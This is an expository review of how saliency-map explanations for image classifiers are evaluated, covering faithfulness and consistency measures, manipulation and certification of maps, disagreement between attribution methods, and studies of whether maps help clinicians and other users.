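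In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from their own experiments that existing evaluations compare saliency maps neither fairly nor meaningfully, partly because the evaluations rest on unstated assumptions. That seems too strong if it means that the tests measure nothing, since a deletion curve with a stated fill does measure one network's behaviour. But a report can mislead readers if it calls the result "faithfulness" without stating the fill.

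### What a passed test supports

Suppose a company tells a hospital that its saliency maps have "passed faithfulness testing". If the test was weight randomisation, this means that the maps change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones, but random noise can also pass this test. If the company used planted features, it means that the method found a known cue in a network built for the test.

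A deletion test on the company's own classifier supports a more useful statement. The breast MRI results, for example, show that this classifier's confidence fell faster on average when attention masking removed patches in the order given by Grad-CAM than when it removed them in random order. This statement is specific to the classifier, the type of image, the removal method and the comparison, so someone needs to run the test again if any of these changes.

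Even then, the result is an average over 116 scans, and the map for a particular patient may be one of the bad ones. A doctor who doubts it can have the highlighted region of that patient's scan replaced, preferably with more than one kind of fill, and the classifier run again each time. If the score stays high every time, the region wasn't necessary for this prediction but may still have been sufficient. The next step is to remove other regions likely to support the prediction as well, first separately and then together. Only an experiment with doctors can show whether these tests improve their decisions.

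## Consistency across inputs, methods and models

Suppose a hospital X-rays a patient twice within a minute. The classifier reports pneumonia with the same confidence both times, but the saliency map highlights a patch of lung on one film and the metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side on the other. The doctor will probably stop relying on the maps. That may be the right reaction, but both maps could be correct if the classifier responded to different things on the two films.

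Consistency means that maps vary little across changes that should not matter. Researchers use the word for four different comparisons:

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The image, slightly | network and method | a second film of the same patient |
| The random run | network, image and method | RISE with a new set of random masks |
| The attribution method | network and image | Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients |
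| The network | image and method | a fine-tuned classifier, or a rival with the same accuracy |

### Measuring how much a map changes

For small changes to the image, a common measure is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $r$ is the maximum distance between $x$ and the second image $x'$. A related measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map within that distance, without the division.

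Rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels by importance. It is 1 when the orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Overlap compares only the highlighted regions, either as the share of the top $k$ pixels that the maps have in common or as their intersection over union (IoU) after thresholding.

Overlap can overstate or understate how similar two saliency maps are. If two unrelated maps each highlight 80 per cent of the image, they share 64 per cent of it by chance and together cover 96 per cent, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. But if a map consists of isolated pixels and all of them move by one position, the overlap can drop to zero although a doctor would see no difference. Overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the highlighted regions.

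### Random runs of one method

RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP use random masks, and SmoothGrad uses random noise, so their maps differ slightly from run to run. For the two-feature pneumonia score, RISE with unlimited masks ranks the lung patch (1.25) above the metal letter (1). With only 10 masks, about one run in five reverses this order. With 100 masks, about one run in a hundred does, and with 1,000, practically none do.

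The network and the image are the same in every run, so this variation between runs contains no information about either and only makes the map less trustworthy. It is also the easiest kind to reduce, because taking four times as many samples halves the error. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the number of samples, the random seeds and the variance between runs.

A tester should first measure how much a method's maps vary between runs on the same image. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes an experiment that added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. The class probability barely changed, but the maps changed considerably, and LIME's changed the most. Since LIME's maps can also differ between two runs on the same image, only the variation beyond that level is due to the added noise.

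### Why a faithful map may have to change

The earlier "abnormal" score is $f(t) = |t|$, where $t$ is how much brighter than normal a region of lung is. Two films with $t = 0.01$ and $t = -0.01$ look identical to a doctor and both score 0.01. Brightening the region would raise the first film's score and lower the second's, so the slope is $+1$ on the first and $-1$ on the second. A faithful map of slopes must therefore change sign between them.

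The local Lipschitz constant is then at least $2 / 0.02 = 100$, and it grows without limit as the two films become more alike. A method that returned the same map for every image would have a constant of 0, the best possible value, but its maps would contain no information about the classifier. The edge detector also scores well, because its output barely changes when the image barely changes. The original gradient map is stable here, with a value of 1 for both films, only because it discards the sign, which is what changed.

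### Why maps change while predictions hold

For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the class score and its gradient change by approximately

$$S(x + \delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad \nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the image changes. In the first expression, the effects of many small pixel changes can cancel out and leave the score unchanged. In the second, high curvature can still change the slopes a lot. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map is the same for every image.

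Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) add in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that images have so many pixels that changes too small to see can have a large combined effect on the map. A ReLU network is an extreme case because its score is a surface of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient jumps at the creases, even though the score changes gradually.

For example, suppose a classifier's pneumonia score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the strength of the stronger of two signs, where $x_1$ is the strength of the lung patch and $x_2$ that of the metal letter. On one film the patch is slightly stronger, and on the other the letter is.

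| | Film (1, 0.99) | Film (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value, baseline zero | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The gradient switches from the patch to the letter. Integrated Gradients switches too, because the stronger sign on the film is also stronger at every point on the line from the baseline. The Shapley value hardly changes, because it averages over the orders in which the signs could appear, and whichever sign appears first receives nearly all the credit. All of these numbers are correct, but each method answers a different question, and a tiny difference in strength matters more to some of those questions than to others.

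Ghorbani and colleagues tested how small changes to an image affect its saliency map, using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, which is hard to see. On average, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the map came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. Two unrelated maps would share about 2 per cent of these pixels. However, the broad shape of the maps stayed mostly intact, so a doctor looking at a blurred overlay might not notice the change.

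Deliberate changes disrupted the maps far more, moving the highlighting to a different part of the photograph without changing the predicted class. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to manipulate. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that barely visible changes to an image could make its map look like almost anything, including a line of text, while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They traced the problem to the network's geometry and derived an upper limit on how much a map can be changed.

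Ghorbani and colleagues defend the attribution methods by arguing that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each image, so if the maps for two indistinguishable images differ, the fragility is in the network. This is right for the gradient, and it explains why a better formula for computing it would not help. But a pathologist who used the map to choose where to take a biopsy would still have a problem if the two maps pointed to different places.

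### Smoothing the map

For $f(t) = |t|$, the plain gradient is 1 at $t = 0.01$ and −1 at $t = -0.01$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 it gives 0.08 and −0.08 instead. The change in the map per unit of change in the image falls from 100 to 8, but the map no longer shows how steep the score is at the original image.

This loss matters only to someone who needs the exact slope. If the question is how the score responds to changes of about 0.1, the smoothed number is the better answer. Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, makes this precise. It compares the change in score that the map predicts with the actual change when random noise $I$ is subtracted from the image:

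$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

At $t = 0.01$, with the same noise as before, the exact slope of 1 has an infidelity of 0.017. The smoothed slope of 0.08 has an infidelity of 0.0085, half as much and the lowest possible for any single number. Sarpong and Commey also report more generally that smoothing lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen infidelity. An explanation can therefore be both stable and faithful to the function over a neighbourhood, even though stability conflicts with faithfulness at one point.

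Smoothing requires extra computation. With 50 noisy copies, the sampling error in this example is about 0.14, which is larger than the smoothed slope, so two runs on the same film could easily give slopes with opposite signs. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 copies.

### Certifying individual pixels

A smoothed map usually changes less, but nothing guarantees it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee for individual pixels. They run an attribution method on many noisy copies of an image and label a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each copy as important. If a pixel is important in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, they certify it as important. They certify unimportant pixels in the same way and leave the rest undecided. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, no change to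 the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can alter the certified labels. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and $\tau = 0.75$. Then $R$ is about 0.17. The size of a change, for comparison with $R$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. If only one value changes, it can change by 0.17, or 43 of 255 brightness levels. But if all 150,528 values in a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels change equally, each can change by only about a tenth of a level. The map may well survive larger changes, but the certificate does not cover them.

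More noise gives a larger radius, but the network also performs worse on noisier copies. The guarantee applies to the new map of certified pixels, not to the original map. A method that highlighted the same central square in every image would have all its pixels certified, so Anani and colleagues also tested whether the certified pixels were in the right part of a mosaic and whether deleting them lowered the network's confidence. Of the 12 methods tested on five networks, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE had the best balance.

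### Training a network to have steadier maps

Since curvature belongs to the network, a developer can also try to reduce it during training. For a network with a single layer, $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the bound

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |h''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

so the gradient map is steadier when the activation function $h$ has less curvature or the weights are smaller. They combined two ways of making a deeper network smoother. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause mistakes, which teaches the network to keep its prediction when the image changes slightly. A smoothing block then blurs the network's internal feature maps near the start.

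The table gives their results for gradient maps on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes). "Relative instability" is how much the map changes compared with how much the network's raw scores change, and lower is better.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
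| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable when noise was added to the images, and smoothing improved them further. But relative instability got worse, and the smoothing block only partly reversed this. Other blurring filters did better on ImageNette, where one reached 2.52. The measure itself is also somewhat suspect, because for $|t|$ the two films have identical scores and opposite slopes, so a perfectly correct map would have infinite relative instability.

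The trust ratings come from 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who each rated 60 maps of CIFAR-10 images and small pictures of clothing. In side-by-side comparisons, 58 per cent chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, and 15 per cent chose the ordinary network's. But the smoothed network made about twice as many errors as the ordinary one on both sets of images. It was far more accurate on images altered to fool it, so the higher trust may have been warranted for such images, but the students did not know which network had produced each map. The study did not test whether the maps helped anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

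Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, made gradient maps steadier by training with a higher learning rate. The network then changes its weights in larger steps and tends to settle where the curvature is lower. This required almost no additional computation, while they report that penalising curvature directly takes about four times as much computation as their approach.

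The benefit often did not extend to attention maps in vision transformers. Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, and higher learning rates allow the network to concentrate them on fewer patches. Concentrated attention can shift much further when the image changes than attention spread almost evenly. Replacing softmax attention with another form restored the benefit, but Mehrpanah and colleagues treat this as a test of their theory rather than a finished solution.

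### When methods disagree

Two methods can produce different maps even if each is perfectly stable. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. They worried about a different set of top features, a different order, or a feature that counted for the prediction in one explanation and against it in another.

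Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four calculate the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. One of these counts every shared feature, and the other three count only those with the same rank, the same sign or both. The remaining two measures are rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. In the two-feature pneumonia score, the gradient ranks the letter first and Integrated Gradients ranks the patch first, so their agreement on the single top feature is 0 and their rank correlation is −1.

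On photographs, agreement depended heavily on the pair of methods. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP across superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad across pixels. Neither correlation measures whether the maps are right. LIME and KernelSHAP both remove superpixels and fit a weighted linear model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline value and SmoothGrad doesn't, so there is little reason to expect them to rank single pixels alike.

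When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations of a model that used tabular data, 86 per cent of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of deciding at all. Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this disagreement is not a conflict, because methods that compute different quantities have no reason to agree. They propose four steps for investigating it:

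1. Check that both methods explain the same class score and use the same features, such as pixels or superpixels.
2. Compare their baselines and how they represent missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these checks don't explain the difference.

The investigation of the two-feature score ends at the second step. Integrated Gradients uses an empty film as its baseline and the gradient has no baseline, so a doctor must decide which question to ask before choosing a map.

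This protocol will mostly uncover differences in definition, plus a few programming errors and runs with too few samples, because two methods that match in every respect would compute the same number. A sceptic could object, with some reason, that this defines disagreement away. The protocol is still more useful than choosing a favourite method, because a doctor who knows how the baselines differ can understand what each map shows.

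Developers can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods during training, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement a setting they control. This may produce a network that really is simpler to explain. For a linear model, for instance, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, removal and Shapley values all coincide when the baseline is zero. But after such training, agreement between the chosen methods is no longer independent evidence that their maps are faithful, because developers trained the network to produce it.

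### When the network changes

To adapt a network trained on photographs to X-rays, developers often train only its last layer first and then fine-tune all the layers. In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Elangovan and Ting compared saliency maps from before and after the fine-tuning. They used three networks and 2,430 chest X-rays that all three classified correctly at both stages. They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of the feature grid by its own slope, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher derivatives to set each cell's weight.

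The table shows how similar the maps from the two stages were, first by the overlap of the highlighted regions and then by the correlation of the scores across the whole map.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

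InceptionV3 has the most stable maps under LayerCAM when stability is measured by overlap, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on both the network and the method, and that a claim of stable explanations means little unless it names the method. They add that developers cannot simply pick the best method for each network, because there is no agreed way to choose it.

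The correlations strengthen this conclusion, though the paper does not emphasise how. ResNet50V2 is the least stable network by overlap and the most stable by correlation, under both methods. InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps have the highest overlap in the table and the lowest correlation. Large highlighted regions could explain this, since they overlap substantially wherever they are. Anyone claiming stability therefore has to state the measure as well.

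The reversal between InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 is less pronounced than it looks. The averages give tuberculosis 53 per cent of the weight, although only 4 per cent of the test films show it. When the five classes are weighted equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks (0.768 against 0.736), while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows (0.723 against 0.609). Pneumonia is the only single class in which the order of the two networks reverses.

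Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 where explanations are critical, because its overlap hardly depends on the method. That advice assumes a map should stay the same during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning raised InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. A network that improves as much as InceptionV3 did has probably learned to use different evidence, even on films it already classified correctly, and a faithful map should show that change.

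### Equally accurate models with different reasons

If every pneumonia film from one hospital shows both a patch in the lung and a letter marked on the film, a classifier that uses the patch and one that uses the letter can be equally accurate at that hospital. Their saliency maps should still differ, and the difference matters to a hospital that marks its films with other letters, where the classifier that uses the letter could fail.

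*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations, though with tabular data, not images. Across 24 datasets, it compared SHAP values for cases in which five models all made the same prediction. In 35.4 per cent of comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two models built from decision trees, but only 0.415 between a tree model and a linear one. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high-risk, the most important feature was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the linear model.

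Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to what each type of model can represent. A tree model can learn that two features matter only in combination, whereas a linear model has to give each feature a separate weight. In a further experiment, pairs of neural networks agreed less (0.552 on average) than pairs of tree models (0.717) or linear models (0.827), probably because training can lead the same type of network to different solutions.

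Some of the gap in the comparison between tree and linear models may come from the difference in method, because Thackshanaramana calculated exact SHAP values for the trees but approximated them with KernelSHAP for the linear model. With LIME for both kinds of model, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261, though LIME's linear approximation may hide real differences. Comparisons between two tree models avoid this problem, and the explanations still fall well short of perfect agreement.

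The study also proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that make the same prediction. When four models scored above 0.7, their explanations agreed with that of a fifth model 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they scored below 0.5. A high score suggests that most models trained on the data use the same features. It doesn't show that the map for the hospital's own classifier is faithful, and a low score is no reason to reject that map if the classifier really does use different features from the other models.

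### Which inconsistencies count against a map

Variation between random runs always counts against a map. An auditor can judge other kinds of variation by checking whether the network's behaviour changed along with the map. For example, if a fine-tuned classifier's map moves from the letter to the lung, the auditor can cover the letter and run both versions of the classifier. If the old version's score falls and the new one's doesn't, the change in the map reflects an improvement in the classifier. If the letter and the patch of lung matter exactly as much as before, by whatever definition of importance the method uses, the map has changed for no good reason.

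When two methods produce different saliency maps, the disagreement is evidence against at least one of the maps only if both are meant to measure the same thing. Methods that agree can still be wrong, because they may share a flaw, such as a baseline that hides the importance of dark regions.

The two films at the start need the same kind of check. If the classifier uses only the stronger of two signs, the patch and the letter, then covering one of them hardly changes the score on either film, but covering both removes it. In that case, both gradient maps were correct, and the jump between them reflects a 1 per cent difference in strength. But the doctor needs to know that the letter alone would have been enough for a report of pneumonia, and neither map shows this.

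## Usefulness to the people who read the map

Here, a saliency map is useful if people do a stated task measurably better when they see it. A map can be faithful and consistent without being useful. A doctor hopes to make better decisions with the pneumonia map than without it, and only an experiment with people can show whether that happens. The task matters because the same map can help with one task and hinder another.

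Most experiments use one of three tasks. In the first, people predict the model's output, such as whether a classifier will report pneumonia on a new X-ray. Auditors need this skill to foresee where a model will fail. In the second, people try to spot the model's errors, which doctors have to do with every prediction they see. In the third, people classify the image themselves with the model's help, and researchers score their answers against the true diagnosis.

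### Liking a map and benefiting from it

Researchers often ask people how much they like a map or trust the model, because a questionnaire is easier to run than an experiment. The answers are a poor guide to usefulness. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models, mostly saliency maps. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported that explanations increased it. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found that explanations helped, and two found that they made the problem worse.

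Extra trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. Clinicians can also misjudge how much they understand. In one reviewed study, 27 ophthalmologists read six types of model output, and their ratings of their own understanding often didn't match their actual understanding.

### What 68 studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies that measured how saliency maps affected people's performance, and left out studies that only asked for opinions. Forty-seven of the 68 compared performance with and without maps.

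| Result found somewhere in the study | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps helped | 26 | 55.3% |
| Maps made no difference | 33 | 70.2% |
| Maps did harm | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one study can appear in several rows. If a study found that maps helped when the model was wrong but made no difference when it was right, it counts in the first two rows. The 55 per cent is therefore not the chance that a map will help. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, since a benefit in a single condition counts as much as a consistent one. The quality of the evidence also varies. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance, and at least 62 per cent of them tested laypeople.

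The choice of attribution method had surprisingly little influence on the results, which depended much more on the task. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a model relied on a bias. They rarely helped people classify images, whether easy or hard. In one study, people estimated the age of faces no better with maps than without. Müller's explanation is that they already knew where to look, but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

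Maps did help when people had difficulty knowing where to look. Experienced chess players chose better moves with one type of map but worse moves with two others, which highlighted too many or too few positions. People learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test if maps had highlighted the relevant features during training.

It also mattered whether the model was right, but the effect depended on whether people were studying the model or the image:

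| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task about the model | maps usually don't help, and sometimes do harm | maps often help |
| Task about the image | maps sometimes help | maps don't help, and can lead people to repeat the error |

An odd map is a warning to someone studying the model that it can fail even on an image that looks easy. A map helps someone studying the image find useful evidence when the prediction is correct, but it can also make a wrong prediction look reasonable. Rory Sayres and colleagues found this in 2019 with doctors grading diabetic eye disease, the use Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind for Integrated Gradients. According to Müller, the maps made the doctors more accurate when disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

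A more sensible-looking map doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. Several studies deliberately distorted maps or used maps that highlighted the background, and found little effect on people's performance. In a 2023 experiment, plausible maps, which highlighted sensible places, made people agree with the model whether or not it was right.

### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's output: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, so the experiment tested whether people could apply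 what the example maps taught them about the network to a new image.

Participants who saw maps were right about 8.5 of the 14 photographs on average (60.7 per cent), compared with 7.7 (55.1 per cent) for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Tossing a coin would average 7. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps helped participants learn some of the features the network was sensitive to but gave very limited help in predicting its output. This makes sense, because knowing that a network responds to rails doesn't tell anyone how much rail it needs before it labels a photograph as a train.

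Julien Colin and colleagues (2022) also asked people to predict a model's output, but varied what made this difficult. In the three experiments Müller describes, maps helped people predict the output of a biased model and learn how a model distinguished two similar types of leaf. They did not help with two similar species of fox that the model often confused. Müller suspects that the fox maps looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong, so people could learn nothing from them. More generally, maps became less helpful as the features that separated the two classes became more alike.

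Colin and colleagues included a control that many studies lack, in which some participants saw maps of whatever stood out in the image, computed without the model. These participants predicted the model's output less well than people who saw no map. The real maps therefore helped because they gave participants information about the model, not just because they highlighted something.

HIVE, an evaluation that Sunnie Kim and colleagues published in 2022, made people rely on the maps by hiding the class names. Participants saw an image with four maps, one for each of four possible predictions, under neutral labels such as "class 1". Overall they chose better than chance (25 per cent), but not for every combination of attribution method and whether the model was right. Müller considers this weak evidence of usefulness, because only the maps distinguished the four options and any information would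 beat guessing. Kim and colleagues also found that maps could lead people to accept wrong predictions.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like to choose a method by its deletion area or a similar score. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with their maps, then estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly and predicted whether it would be right on six more.

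| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
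| Trust in the network, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores that Kares and colleagues calculated, although it failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomisation test. People did best with Grad-CAM. They were significantly better at estimating accuracy with it than with Guided Backpropagation or LIME, and significantly better at predicting single images with it than with LIME. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire on them would not have revealed the difference in performance.

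The differences are small, however, and the experiment only compared the three methods with each other. It had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of them helped.

Kares and colleagues also looked within each group to see whether people were better at judging the network on classes whose maps scored better. For the deletion area and the share of the map inside the object's box, every significant relation was in the expected direction. For the other scores, at least one significant relation was in the opposite direction. For example, with Grad-CAM and LIME, people did better on classes whose maps changed more when the image changed slightly. These relations are based on only 12 classes, which differ in more than their maps. A class that the network nearly always recognises might have tidy maps and also be easy to judge.

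Colin and colleagues likewise found that faithfulness scores did not predict how useful a map was. A map can correctly show which pixels lower the class score when deleted and still not help a person answer the question they have.

### Appropriate reliance

A doctor relies on a model appropriately by accepting its correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Researchers have to measure these separately, because an overall improvement can hide worse decisions on either the correct outputs or the wrong ones.

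Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and people who overrule it are right exactly when it is wrong. Without maps, people accept 85 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. With maps, these rates rise to 95 and 70 per cent.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 | 76 |
| Right answers overruled | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 14 |
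| Wrong answers overruled | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 82 |

Correct decisions rise from 78 to 82, which a developer could fairly advertise as an improvement, but accepted errors also rise from 10 to 14. The maps make people more willing to accept the model's answers, right or wrong, and this helps on balance because most of the answers are right. Telling people to trust the model more might have the same effect.

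The result depends on the model's accuracy $p$. If $a$ is the share of right answers that people accept and $b$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

$$\text{correct decisions} = p\,a + (1 - p)(1 - b)$$

The maps raise $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2, so they help only if $0.1\,p > 0.2\,(1 - p)$, which means the model must be right more than two-thirds of the time. At a new hospital where the model was right only 60 per cent of the time, the same maps and habits would reduce correct decisions from 71 to 69 in 100.

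Whether the maps help also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the original example, users with the maps reject eight fewer right answers but accept four more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when the wrong answer misses a cancer, the maps do more harm than good even though more decisions are correct.

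Maps could also change people's behaviour in a worse way. Müller describes a 2023 experiment in which maps made people agree more often with the model's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

### Trials with clinicians

To measure what a map adds for doctors, an experimenter needs to compare their decisions when they see the model's prediction with the map and when they see the prediction alone, and to include cases in which the model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did both in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia,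 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used the standard model with its image-based explanations, compared with using no model. That gain reflects both the predictions and the explanations. A summary of the trial by Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not prevent the loss, which was still 9.1 points when they were shown.

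University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model whose explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations accurately showed what the model relied on, but clinicians still followed it and made errors. A faithful map protects patients only if the person reading it recognises when the model is relying on the wrong features and acts on that knowledge.

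Ud Din and colleagues describe another trial that separated the map from the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first without a model, then with its predictions, and then with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when the maps were added. The gain from adding the maps amounts to one extra correct answer for every five surgeons and was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues count the trial among the 23 of 34 studies (68 per cent) with a positive effect on decisions because they compare accuracy with both predictions and maps to accuracy without a model. The 68 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the maps themselves help.

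Their review also includes the only test during live clinical work, in which 45 physicians in an emergency department received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, adding more layers of explanation made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, but didn't affect trust.

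*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that marked part of a chest X-ray with explanations that showed similar earlier cases. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with suggestions from a simulated assistant. The type of explanation changed their diagnostic performance and their trust, even when they weren't aware of it. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors to report whether a map affects them.

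Reviews of the clinical evidence have found mixed results. A 2026 review of many kinds of explanation, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six, and worsened it in two. The median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had only 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 per cent of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

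Some of the positive results come from experiments that couldn't have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its experiment included only cases where the advice was correct. In such an experiment, anything that makes people accept more advice raises their accuracy. In the invented example above, such an experiment would have shown only the rise in acceptance from 85 to 95 per cent.

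### Whether explanations can calibrate trust

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanations fail at their main purpose, which is to help users trust a model as much as it deserves. They cite experiments with language models in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They also argue that people don't need to understand a system to trust it. Patients have safely taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, even though scientists don't fully understand how. Afroogh and colleagues would have experts test and certify AI systems in the same way, and keep explanations mainly as a tool for developers.

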